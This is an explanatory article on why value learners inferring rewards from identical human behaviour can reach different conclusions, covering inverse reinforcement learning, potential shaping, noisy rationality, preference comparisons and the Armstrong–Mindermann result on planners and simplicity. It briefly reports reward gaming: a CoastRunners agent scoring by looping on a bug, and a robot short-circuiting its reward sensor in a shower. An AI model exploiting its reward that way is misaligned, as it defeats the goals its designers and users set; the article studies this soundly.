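# Why AI systems that learn values from the same human behaviour can learn different values

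## Learning values from behaviour: the basic concepts

Value learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can infer what people want from what they do, say or choose. A system that does this is called a *value learner*. The older approach is for a programmer to write the goal down, but written goals often lead to behaviour nobody wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round and round. Learning the goal from people looks safer, because their behaviour carries a lot of information about what they care about, much of which they would struggle to put into words.

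Behaviour alone is not enough to determine what someone cares about. Two AI systems can learn from the same record of a person's actions, predict those actions equally well, and still reach different conclusions about what she wants. Explaining how this happens requires a few definitions.

### From wants to behaviour

An *environment* is the setting in which someone acts. It consists of the situations that can arise, the actions available, and the probabilities with which actions lead to new situations. For a commuter, the situations might be "at home", "on the ring road", "stuck in traffic" and "at work", and taking the ring road at eight o'clock might lead to a jam one day in five.

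A *reward function* represents what the agent wants, which the description of the environment leaves out. It is a rule that gives a number to each situation, action or outcome, such as minus one for every minute on the road and minus fifteen for paying a toll. The goal is a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted, so that a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

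A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a driver's policy might be to take the ring road with 90% probability each morning and the toll bridge otherwise. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

The *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns what a person wants (her reward function) into what she does (her policy). Two commuters may both want the shortest journey, but one checks the traffic report every morning while the other takes the road she has always taken. They have the same reward function but different planners. Armstrong and Mindermann write the planner as a function p that maps a reward function R to a policy π, so that p(R) = π. In their model, p includes all of a person's good sense and all of her biases.

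An observer sees the policy, or samples of it, but not R or p. A learner therefore has to assume something about the planner, and this assumption is called its *rationality model*. The simplest model is that people always do what is best by their own values. If a friend drives ten minutes out of her way to avoid a two-pound toll, and we conclude that ten minutes are worth less than two pounds to her, we are using this model, probably without noticing.

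That conclusion is also a small example of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that does well by it. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, Parr (2024) argues for the inverse approach by asking, "What are you optimizing when you ride a bicycle?" Most good cyclists could easily show someone how to ride but could not say what they are optimizing.

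Copying the policy would be simpler than inferring the reward behind it, but a copied policy is of little use in situations the person has never faced, and it cannot do better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann give both as reasons to prefer a reward function, and add that a reward function is usually much shorter and easier to interpret. Economics offers a similar argument for learning what people want. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when governments change regulations, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour makes bad forecasts under new rules. A forecaster who knows what people want can work out what they will do next. The difficulty for value learning is that the new settings in which a learned reward is meant to be useful are also the ones in which two equally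 good explanations of the old behaviour may imply different actions.

### The problem as Russell and Ng stated it

Cao and colleagues trace the question to control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal policies. They then trace it to economists of the 1970s, who wanted to determine utility functions from observations. Russell (1998) posed it for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Cao and colleagues, he already saw that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a unique reward function.

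Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Their result, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate as the field's fundamental theorem, amounts to a list of inequalities. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the person's policy π from then on. Her policy is optimal exactly when, for every situation s and every alternative action a,

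Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a).

In words: a single departure from what she does never pays.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every Q is zero, every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, and the reward passes the test whatever the person did. A commuter who wants nothing has no reason to prefer the ring road or the toll bridge, so any route she takes is as good as any other. Any constant reward passes for the same reason. Amin and Singh point out that watching her in further environments does not help, since the zero reward passes there too. On this rationality model, then, no series of observations can establish that a person wants anything. A cleverer algorithm could not solve this problem. Any algorithm guaranteed to recognise people who want nothing would misjudge some people who do want something, because a person without wants may behave exactly as they do.

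Ruling out the zero reward would not help much. Cao and colleagues describe another family of rewards, the simplest of which gives one point for doing whatever the person does and nothing for doing anything else. The observed policy is the only optimal one under this reward, but the reward is hardly more informative than zero. It implies that the commuter turns left at the church because she likes turning left there. Ng and Russell called this excess of possible answers *degeneracy*. They treated it as a key issue in every version of the problem and used rules of thumb to prefer some rewards to others.

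### Cake or salad

Suppose a woman eats lunch in a canteen that offers cake or salad and nothing else, and she takes the cake 73% of the time. Someone who always did what was best for her, and who had any preference between the two, would always take the cake or always take the salad. So the learner needs a rationality model with room for inconsistency. The standard choice is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which a person chooses better options more often, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it with a number β for the person's reliability: near zero she picks almost at random, and when β is large she nearly always picks the best. For a single lunch the formula is

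P(cake) = exp(β·R(cake)) / [exp(β·R(cake)) + exp(β·R(salad))],

and taking the logarithm of the odds turns it into something simpler:

ln[P(cake) / P(salad)] = β·(R(cake) − R(salad)).

Odds of 0.73 to 0.27 are about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. With β set to 1, cake is worth one unit more to her than salad. (The zero reward no longer fits, incidentally. The model of Ng and Russell lets an indifferent person do anything whatever, whereas a noisily rational one would take the cake half the time.)

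So a learner with this rationality model concludes that she prefers cake. A second learner's rationality model includes temptation, a pull towards the cake on the counter that affects what she does but doesn't reflect what she wants. If salad is worth 1 unit more to her than cake, and temptation adds 2 in favour of cake, the log-odds of her taking the cake are −1 + 2 = 1. The second learner therefore also predicts that she will take the cake 73% of the time, but it concludes that she prefers salad and gives in to temptation.

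In each case, the planner and the reward function together produce exactly the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *compatible pair*. A *compatible reward* is a reward function that predicts exactly the observed behaviour under a given rationality model. Neither learner has miscalculated, and both explanations are plausible. People explain their friends' behaviour in both ways, and many would explain their own in the second way.

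Noisy rationality is an assumption about people, just as temptation is, rather than a neutral default. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that it explains human behaviour better on various data sets, but they also report that it fails where people depart from rationality in systematic ways. A learner that expects only random slips will interpret a repeated slip as a preference. If the woman in the canteen really does give in to temptation three days out of four, a learner that assumes noise will be wrong about what she values, and a longer record of her choices will make it more confident in that mistake.

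### What more data can and cannot do

Learners sometimes disagree only because they have seen too little behaviour. Seven cakes in ten lunches are consistent with her choosing cake 73% of the time, but also with 60% or 80%. Chance alone typically shifts the observed share by about 14 percentage points over ten lunches, and by about 1.4 points over a thousand. Two learners that start from different guesses about her may therefore disagree after ten lunches and agree after a thousand.

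Cao and colleagues separate this task, estimating the policy, from the inverse problem of inferring the reward. Counting is enough to estimate the policy. The number of times the person took an action in a situation, divided by the number of times she was in that situation, converges on the true probability, provided that the situation keeps recurring. Counting does not help with the inverse problem. After a million lunches, both canteen learners have estimated the 73% to within a tenth of a percentage point, but one still infers that she prefers cake and the other that she prefers salad.

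A quantity is *non-identifiable* if even unlimited data would not determine it. Armstrong and Mindermann model unlimited data by assuming that the learner has perfect knowledge of the person's policy and environment. The learner can then already predict everything the person does, so it would gain nothing from watching her further. Skalse and colleagues also assume unlimited data, but they include other kinds of data, such as comparisons, in which people judge one course of events better than another. If two reward functions induce the same preferences over all courses of events, no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

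### Three ways for learners to differ

Some learned rewards differ only in their numbers. One learner gives cake 1 and salad 0, another gives them 11 and 10, and a third, which assumes the woman is half as reliable (β = ½), gives them 2 and 0. All three predict a 73% chance that she chooses cake, and a canteen manager who relied on any of them would run the kitchen the same way. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or in cents. They prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every reward, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four situations therefore describe the same wants in different units. They call this *representational* unidentifiability and consider it superficial.

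The ambiguity is more serious when rewards agree about everything the person has faced so far but disagree about something new. For example, two learners might both put cake one unit above salad, one because it infers that she likes sweet food and the other because it infers that she likes rich food. Cake is both, so the canteen record cannot distinguish between them. If the canteen then replaces its menu with fruit and cheese, the first learner will predict that she takes the fruit and the second that she takes the cheese, so they would order different lunches for her. Amin and Singh call this *experimental* unidentifiability because it comes from the experiment, and it can be resolved, at least in principle, by watching her choose between fruit and cheese.

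No such remedy is obvious for the learners that differ over temptation. They predict the same choices at the canteen, and with suitable planners they could go on doing so however many menus she meets, but they infer opposite things about what she wants. If each had to run the canteen for her benefit, one would put the cake next to the till and the other would move it out of sight. Armstrong and Mindermann add this problem, which arises when the person's rationality is unknown, to the sources of unidentifiability in Amin and Singh's scheme. They consider it worse than the others because observing her in many tasks need not remove it, and they prove that without some assumption about the planner, her behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

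*Divergence* between two value learners means that, given the same data, they would rank some outcomes or actions differently. The disagreements over fruit and cheese and over whether she wants the cake are both examples. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same ranking as rewards of 11 and 10, so the difference between them is not divergence. A researcher who compared learned rewards number by number would find differences nearly everywhere but learn little from them. Amin and Singh class the zero reward as representational unidentifiability, along with the choice between dollars and cents. By the ranking test, however, a learner that thinks the woman wants nothing diverges from one that thinks she prefers cake, because the first ranks cake level with salad and the second ranks it higher.

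## Rewards that explain the same behaviour when rationality is known

The two canteen learners disagreed because each had a different account of how the woman turns her wants into choices. Suppose both learners now know her planner, including how reliable she is, as well as her environment and her complete policy. Infinitely many reward functions would still explain her behaviour, even if we ignore differences in units, and some of them describe people with very different wants.

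### Potential shaping

A woman walks to work through a town and discounts later rewards with γ = 0.9. One of her routes has a bakery on it. The first learner's reward function gives her no extra reward for being in the bakery. The second learner's reward function is the same, except that it adds 9 points whenever she enters the bakery and subtracts 10 whenever she leaves.

If she enters the bakery at one step and leaves at the next, she gains 9 and then loses 10. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cancels the gain. Staying longer doesn't change this, because the second reward function also subtracts 1 point for each step she stays inside. With one extra step, the additions are 9, −1 discounted to −0.9, and −10 discounted twice to −8.1, which sum to zero. A visit to the bakery therefore adds nothing to her total, and both learners expect her to take the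 same route.

All three numbers come from one formula. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which here is 10 for the bakery and 0 for everywhere else. If she is in situation s, does a and ends up in s', the new reward is

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ·Φ(s') − Φ(s).

Going in adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, coming out adds 0 − 10 = −10, and staying adds 9 − 10 = −1. This change to a reward function is called *potential shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never alters which policies are optimal, whatever the potentials. They were interested in training, where a designer can use shaping to add hints to a reward without changing the best behaviour.

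To see why it works, follow a path through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra terms with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens with every later situation, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. On a path that never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the remainder is −Φ(s₀). On a path that stops, the definition requires the last situation to have a potential of zero, so the remainder is the same. The total therefore changes by an amount that depends only on where she started.

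It follows that Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so every action available to her in situation s loses the same amount. An optimal person takes the action with the highest Q value, and a noisily rational person responds to the differences between Q values, so neither would behave differently.

When the potential is the same everywhere, shaping only adds a constant to every reward. For example, a potential of 10 in all situations lowers every reward by 1, which is the harmless change of numbers that Amin and Singh described. When the potential varies between situations, shaping can also change the difference in reward between two steps. The first learner may give a step into the bakery the same reward as a step into the pharmacy next door, while the second gives the bakery 9 points more. If both learners judged her morning as she entered the bakery, they would disagree about how well it was going,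 but they would agree about the morning as a whole.

### Counting what behaviour fixes

Solving for the reward shows whether potential shaping is the only way that rewards explaining the same behaviour can differ. When a person makes a series of choices, noisy rationality can mean either that she evaluates each action as though she will choose perfectly from then on, or that she allows for her own later randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove that both versions leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward. The second has simpler algebra.

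Write V(s) for the value to her of being in situation s, and r(s, a) for the reward for doing a there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of wherever it leads, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s')]. Noisy rationality links this to behaviour through (1/β)·ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Putting the two together gives

r(s, a) = (1/β)·ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s')].

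V is the only unknown on the right-hand side. The learner can choose any number for V in each situation, and the resulting reward will reproduce her policy exactly. The last two terms are potential shaping again, with Φ = −V, averaged over the situations the action may lead to. Conversely, every reward on situations and actions that produces the same policy has this form, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) state in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

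A count of the unknowns agrees. With |S| situations and |A| actions in each, the reward function consists of |S||A| numbers. The probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so behaviour supplies only |S|(|A| − 1), which is |S| too few. For a commuter with four situations and two actions in each, there are eight rewards to find and four numbers to find them with. Giving her a hundred actions in each situation changes this to 400 rewards and 396 numbers, and the learner is still four short. (One of the four is the harmless constant.)

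The simplest choice is to set V to zero everywhere. The reward for an action is then the logarithm of how often she takes it, divided by β. At the canteen, with β = 1, this gives −0.31 for cake and −1.31 for salad, the same one-unit gap that the first learner found. The results are stranger for choices with later consequences. If someone keeps 95% of her dental appointments, this reward function assigns −0.05 to going to the dentist and −3.0 to staying at home, as if she preferred the visit for its own sake. Other values of V make the appointment unpleasant and healthy teeth valuable, and they predict the same 95%.

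Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the logarithm a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly. It is a poor account of anyone's tastes, but van der Laan and colleagues prove that it correctly gives how much better off she would be, in total, under one policy than under another. Potential shaping subtracts the same amount from the total of every policy that starts from the same place, so the differences between policies stay the same. A learner that wrongly infers that she enjoys dentistry will still judge correctly whether she would be better off skipping every second appointment.

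Skalse and colleagues use the term *ambiguity tolerance* for the degree to which a use of the learned reward gives the same result for every compatible reward. Choosing a policy for the environment that produced the data is a tolerant use. Describing what the person enjoys is not a tolerant use, and choosing a policy for an environment where actions have different consequences is not, in general, tolerant either.

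### The same gap in economics

Economists found this problem first, in *dynamic discrete choice*, the branch of econometrics that infers what people want from their choices over time, such as which jobs they take. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust's own earlier work (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that behaviour does not determine rewards without further restrictions. The earliest of these came out five years before Russell posed the question for machine learning.

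In an economist's model, the person never makes a mistake. At each choice, every action has a private bonus or penalty that she can see and the economist can't, such as one from a craving or a sore knee, and she chooses the action with the highest total value. If these private terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, then the probability that she chooses a given action exactly matches the formula for noisy rationality.

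Machine learning researchers usually derive that formula differently. In *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, the person receives a bonus for keeping her behaviour unpredictable. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models lead to the same equations once they are on the same scale. A given reward function produces the same policy in both, so no record of situations and actions could show which model is right. Rawat and Rust remark that, to an economist, it is unclear why anyone should care how random her own policy is. How one explains the randomness does affect how one reads the canteen record. On the 27% of days when the woman takes the salad, an economist would say that it was the better lunch for her, while a researcher who thinks of the randomness as error would say that she chose it by mistake.

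Economists commonly close this gap by assuming the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation. This adds |S| restrictions, exactly the number missing, so the remaining rewards can be calculated. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. The anchor there is quitting, which earns zero reward and has nothing after it. With β = 1, the formula above becomes V(s) = −ln π(quit|s), so the value to readers of being at a given point in the story can be calculated from the rate at which they quit there.

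An example with invented numbers shows how much the inferred reward depends on the anchor. Suppose that quitting is worth 0 and that a reader has a 5% chance of quitting before this instalment and a 5% chance of quitting before the next one. Both points in the story are then worth −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. With γ = 0.9, the reward for reading this instalment is ln 0.95 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 ≈ 0.25, so she mildly enjoys it. Now suppose that the next break comes at the end of a season, and that stopping there is satisfying in itself and worth 1. That point is then worth 4.0, and the reward for reading this instalment is ln 0.95 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 4.0 ≈ −0.65. On this assumption, she dislikes the instalment and reads it to get to the break. Both versions can predict her behaviour perfectly, given suitable rewards for later instalments. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

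The commuter's beliefs about what her actions lead to must also match the true probabilities, which economists call *rational expectations*, and the learner must know how heavily she discounts the future. If the learner had to infer her beliefs as well, it would face up to 24 more unknowns, because she has four situations and two actions, and each of the eight situation-action pairs has three free probabilities. Occasionally, economists can instead infer beliefs from a known reward. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, whose reward is fairly plain: one for winning the game and zero for losing it. With that reward fixed and some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could infer what servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction.

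### Rewards that depend on how things turn out

In the count above, each reward depended only on the situation and the action. But people also care about how their actions turn out. The commuter who takes the ring road at eight o'clock meets a jam one day in five, and she presumably dislikes it.

Suppose one learner assigns her a reward of −10 for a jam and 0 for a clear road. Her average reward for taking the ring road is then 0.2 × (−10) = −2. A second learner assigns −2 in either case, so the average is the same. A third assigns +30 for a jam and −10 for a clear road, which also averages 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2. She chooses the road but can't control the traffic, so only the average affects what she does. All three learners therefore predict her behaviour equally well, even though the third has inferred that she loves traffic jams.

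Skalse and colleagues use the term *S'-redistribution*, or redistribution over successor states, for any change to the reward R(s, a, s') that keeps its probability-weighted average over next situations s' the same for each situation s and action a. A step that cannot happen has a weight of zero, so its reward can be anything.

Redistribution produces a plainer divergence than the bakery did. The first learner ranks a jam below a clear road and the third ranks it above, so an assistant with some influence over the traffic lights would do opposite things for the commuter depending on which learner it relied on. There are also many more unknowns. With a separate reward for each possible next situation, the commuter's reward function has up to 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 numbers, and her behaviour still supplies only four.

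Earlier mathematical work avoided this by restricting what a reward could depend on. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Ng and Russell let it depend only on the situation, while Cao and colleagues let it depend only on the situation and the action. Either restriction rules out redistribution, but it also makes a claim about the person. For example, attaching the reward to "taking the ring road" alone assumes that, at that step, she doesn't care whether she gets stuck.

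### What each kind of data leaves open

People's comparisons between courses of events are also evidence, alongside their behaviour. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each of several sources of evidence leaves undetermined when the data are unlimited, the environment is fixed and the learner's model of the person is correct. In the table below, a *whole course* begins in one of the environment's normal starting situations and runs on indefinitely. A *fragment* can begin anywhere and have any finite length, including zero. "The unit" means that one can multiply all rewards by the same positive number.

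| What the learner has | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that sometimes takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every situation | Yes |
| A noisily rational policy | Potential shaping; redistribution over successor states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
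| Noisy comparisons of whole courses | Potential shaping with an equal potential at every starting situation; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the unit and impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps single steps in the same order and zero at zero | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole courses | At least the unit, unreachable steps, and potential shaping with an equal potential at every starting situation; sometimes more | Not always |
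| Choices between lotteries over whole courses | The unit, unreachable steps, and potential shaping with an equal potential at every starting situation | Yes |

The rows for noiseless comparisons give limits because Skalse and colleagues found no exact answer that holds in every environment. The noisy rows apply only if the learner knows the person's reliability β. If it doesn't, the unit of the rewards is undetermined there too, since van der Laan and colleagues note that nobody can separate the scale of the rewards from the amount of noise.

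An optimal policy narrows down the reward the least because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. If a driver always takes the ring road, the toll bridge might be slightly worse for her or far worse. The condition that she takes each optimal action some of the time rules out the zero reward, because under that reward all actions would tie and she would sometimes take the bridge.

Comparisons reveal more than behaviour because the person judges events after they have happened. She can say whether she prefers a morning on the ring road with a jam to one without, which removes the ambiguity due to redistribution. Comparing fragments also removes the ambiguity due to potential shaping. A fragment that ends in the bakery includes the 9 points for going in but not the 10-point loss for coming out, so the two learners who agreed about whole mornings will predict different answers.

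Fragments can even fix the reward for a single step outright, if she will compare it with nothing happening at all. If P is the probability that she prefers the step to nothing, then

R(s, a, s') = (1/β)·ln[P / (1 − P)].

This is the canteen formula with "nothing" in place of the salad. The result is exact only if she can say whether she prefers a step to nothing, which is an odd question to ask anyone.

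The rows overlap a good deal. Noisy comparisons of whole courses leave open only changes to the reward that would not affect her ordinary behaviour, so a learner with unlimited comparisons would gain nothing by also watching her commute. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar gaps when the environment stays the same, which limits how much a learner can gain by combining them.

### Why noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones

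Surprisingly, a person's values are easier to infer if she makes mistakes than if she never does. Suppose the commuter makes her journey only once, and ranks a clear run on the ring road first, the toll bridge second and a jam third. If her comparisons are free of noise, they reveal only this order. The values might be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. With an 80% chance of a clear run, the ring road is worth 8 on average in both cases. A learner with the first set of values would therefore send her over the bridge, while a learner with the second would send her round the ring road. The table lists "not always" for noiseless comparisons because an order is not enough to decide between a sure thing and a gamble.

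Comparisons between longer courses of action sometimes fix the relative sizes of rewards. Suppose a person can do either of two things at every step, and she is indifferent between doing the second once and doing the first twice in a row. With γ = 0.9, doing the first twice is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 times as much as doing it once, so the second must be worth 1.9 times the first, and only the unit is undetermined. Skalse and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that noiseless comparisons can be very informative. They pair it with an environment in which one opening step earns a positive reward and everything afterwards earns zero, so any positive value for that reward gives the same order of preferences.

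The learner can use lotteries to measure how strongly the commuter prefers one outcome to another. It can offer her a choice between the bridge for certain and a gamble between a clear run and a jam, and vary the odds until she has no preference. If that happens at a 90% chance of a clear run, the value she places on the bridge is nine tenths of the way from that of a jam to that of a clear run. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such choices determine a person's values except for the unit and the zero point.

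Noisy choices also reveal how far apart two options are in value, without any lotteries. A noisily rational person chooses the worse option more often when the two are close, so her error rate measures the gap. With β = 1, choosing a clear run over the bridge 73% of the time implies a gap of about 1, and choosing the bridge over a jam 99.99% of the time implies a gap of about 9.2.

These distances are accurate only if the formula that converts frequencies into values is. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the precise structure of the noise. Suppose the commuter misspeaks one time in ten, whatever the options are. Her error rate is then the same for every comparison, so it can't be used to infer how much more she values one option than the other.

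A less drastic change can also make two learners disagree. Suppose a second learner has the same record but assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. From the 73% and the 99.99% it infers gaps of 0.61 and 3.7. The first learner estimates that the drop from the bridge to a jam is about nine times the drop from a clear run to the bridge, while the second estimates about six times. When the chance of a jam is 12%, the first therefore ranks the bridge higher and the second ranks the ring road higher. Asking her to compare a clear run with a jam would eventually distinguish the two learners, but it would take hundreds of thousands of answers, because the first predicts that she will choose the jam about four times in 100,000 and the second predicts less than once.

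## Rewards that explain the same behaviour when rationality is unknown

A learner that knows a person's planner can rule out most rewards, though infinitely many remain compatible with the person's behaviour. Without that knowledge it can't rule out any, as the canteen example shows.

Let d be how much more the woman values cake than salad, and let b be the pull of temptation. She takes the cake 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1, so any account of her in these terms has to satisfy

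β·d + b = 1.

The first canteen learner sets β = 1, d = 1 and b = 0. The second keeps β = 1 but sets d = −1 and b = 2. A third, stranger solution, with β = −1, d = −1 and b = 0, describes a woman who prefers salad, feels no temptation, and tends to pick whatever she likes less. All three predict the same lunches.

Her behaviour gives the learner only one number, but the equation β·d + b = 1 has three unknowns. The learner can choose any value of d, even one that favours salad by a million, and always balance the equation by setting b = 1 − β·d.

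### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that in every environment, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it is given. A commuter with this planner would take the ring road whether she hated traffic jams or loved them. Behaviour therefore places no restriction on the reward, and it rules out only those planners that cannot produce the policy for any reward.

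Some of the resulting explanations are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate. For a commuter who always takes the ring road, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and drives to work anyway |
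| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | She likes each turn for its own sake and never looks ahead |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | She hates each turn and always does what she hates most |

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both the planner and the reward function negated, and negating both parts of any compatible pair gives another compatible pair. The negated reward function, −R, is R with all its signs changed. The negated planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with that function's negative. Given −R, −p therefore does what p would do with −(−R), which is R, so p with R and −p with −R always produce the same behaviour.

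Suppose a mother wants her children to be healthy and is fairly good at looking after them. Her behaviour also fits the reversed account, in which she wants them to be ill and is very bad at making them ill. This account contains as much detail about her as the right one, so it can't be dismissed as an empty formula. A system that acted on it would try to make the children ill.

### What the ignorance can cost

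The usual measure of such a mistake is *regret*. A policy's regret under a reward function R is the expected total reward of the best policy for R minus the policy's own expected total reward. If salad is worth 1 to the woman in the canteen and cake is worth 0, an assistant that orders cake for her on ten days has a regret of 10.

Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If every kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether to stay in the shower or bake cakes, because the readings for cakes might be the faulty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a faulty signal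 in the same sense.

The bound is that whatever policy a system follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Everitt and colleagues prove it by pairing each reward function with its opposite. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the system acts for t steps. The opposite of R gives 1 − R in every situation, so a policy that earns G under R earns t − G under the opposite. Now choose the R for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and let them earn M and m. The largest possible regret is M − m. If R is the true reward, a system that earns G has a regret of M − G. If the opposite is true, the policy that was worst is now best and earns t − m, so the system's regret is

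(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

An assistant that orders cake every day risks a regret of 10. If it alternates between cake and salad, its regret is 5 whichever she prefers, and no other plan has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates the bound with a similar example, in which a system can move between two situations but doesn't know which one carries the reward. Its best plan is to alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value in either case.

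This is a worst case for a system that treats every reward function as possible, and it doesn't mean that learners usually do so badly. A learner that gave the reversed account of the mother a probability of one in a thousand would nearly always serve such mothers well. But it couldn't have got that figure from her behaviour, which is equally probable under both accounts. One of the three NIPS 2018 reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper saw little new in this part of the work, since Everitt and colleagues already had the theorem, and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity more.

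### Why short explanations are no better

Researchers usually get around results of this kind with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations. It seems that the rule should work here too, because the indifferent planner appears to need an enormous list of what the commuter would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a degenerate pair doesn't need such a list. They measure an object's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a sensible planner and reward for the commuter take a million bits. Adding an instruction that applies the planner to the reward gives a program for her policy. The indifferent pair then needs only an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero. If all these additions come to 100 bits, the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.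 The greedy pair instead needs a loop that finds the largest reward and a line that returns 1 when an action matches the policy, and reversing a pair takes two minus signs.

The same additions can produce the degenerate pairs from any compatible pair, including the simplest. In this example, each degenerate pair is therefore at most about 100 bits longer than the simplest explanation of her behaviour.

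The proof depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single digit 0 could stand for the sensible account while everything else needed an extremely long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if building any of the three degenerate pairs, or reversing a pair, adds at most c bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and that a pair and its reverse differ by at most c bits. They give no value for c, requiring only that it be intuitively low, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. In ordinary programming languages each construction takes a few lines, so the condition is mild.

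But even a small c can matter a great deal. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so 100 extra bits divide it by 2¹⁰⁰, or about a million trillion trillion. If the sensible account were the shortest, and each degenerate pair were 100 bits longer, a learner with this prior would be practically certain of the sensible account. An earlier version of the proof placed the degenerate pairs among the simplest ones, and the reviewer made the related complaint that this description covers an exponentially large number of pairs if the constant is large. Showing that Occam's razor fails therefore requires showing that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate pairs, not just that those pairs are nearly the simplest.

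The two minus signs in a reversal might also add 20 bits, which would give the shorter version odds of about a million to one. But the theorem doesn't establish which version is shorter. If a reward function is easier to write as a list of harms than as a list of goods, the wrong version could be the shorter one.

Counting running time as well as program length changes little. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it must run the policy once for every action it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the delay almost disappears if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner also fails, since zero is the simplest possible reward and the greedy planner is about as simple as planners get. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude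 all three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures, such as a commuter who is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. They call a sensible account "reasonable", meaning that it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They can't define the term formally, because doing so would probably solve the whole problem.

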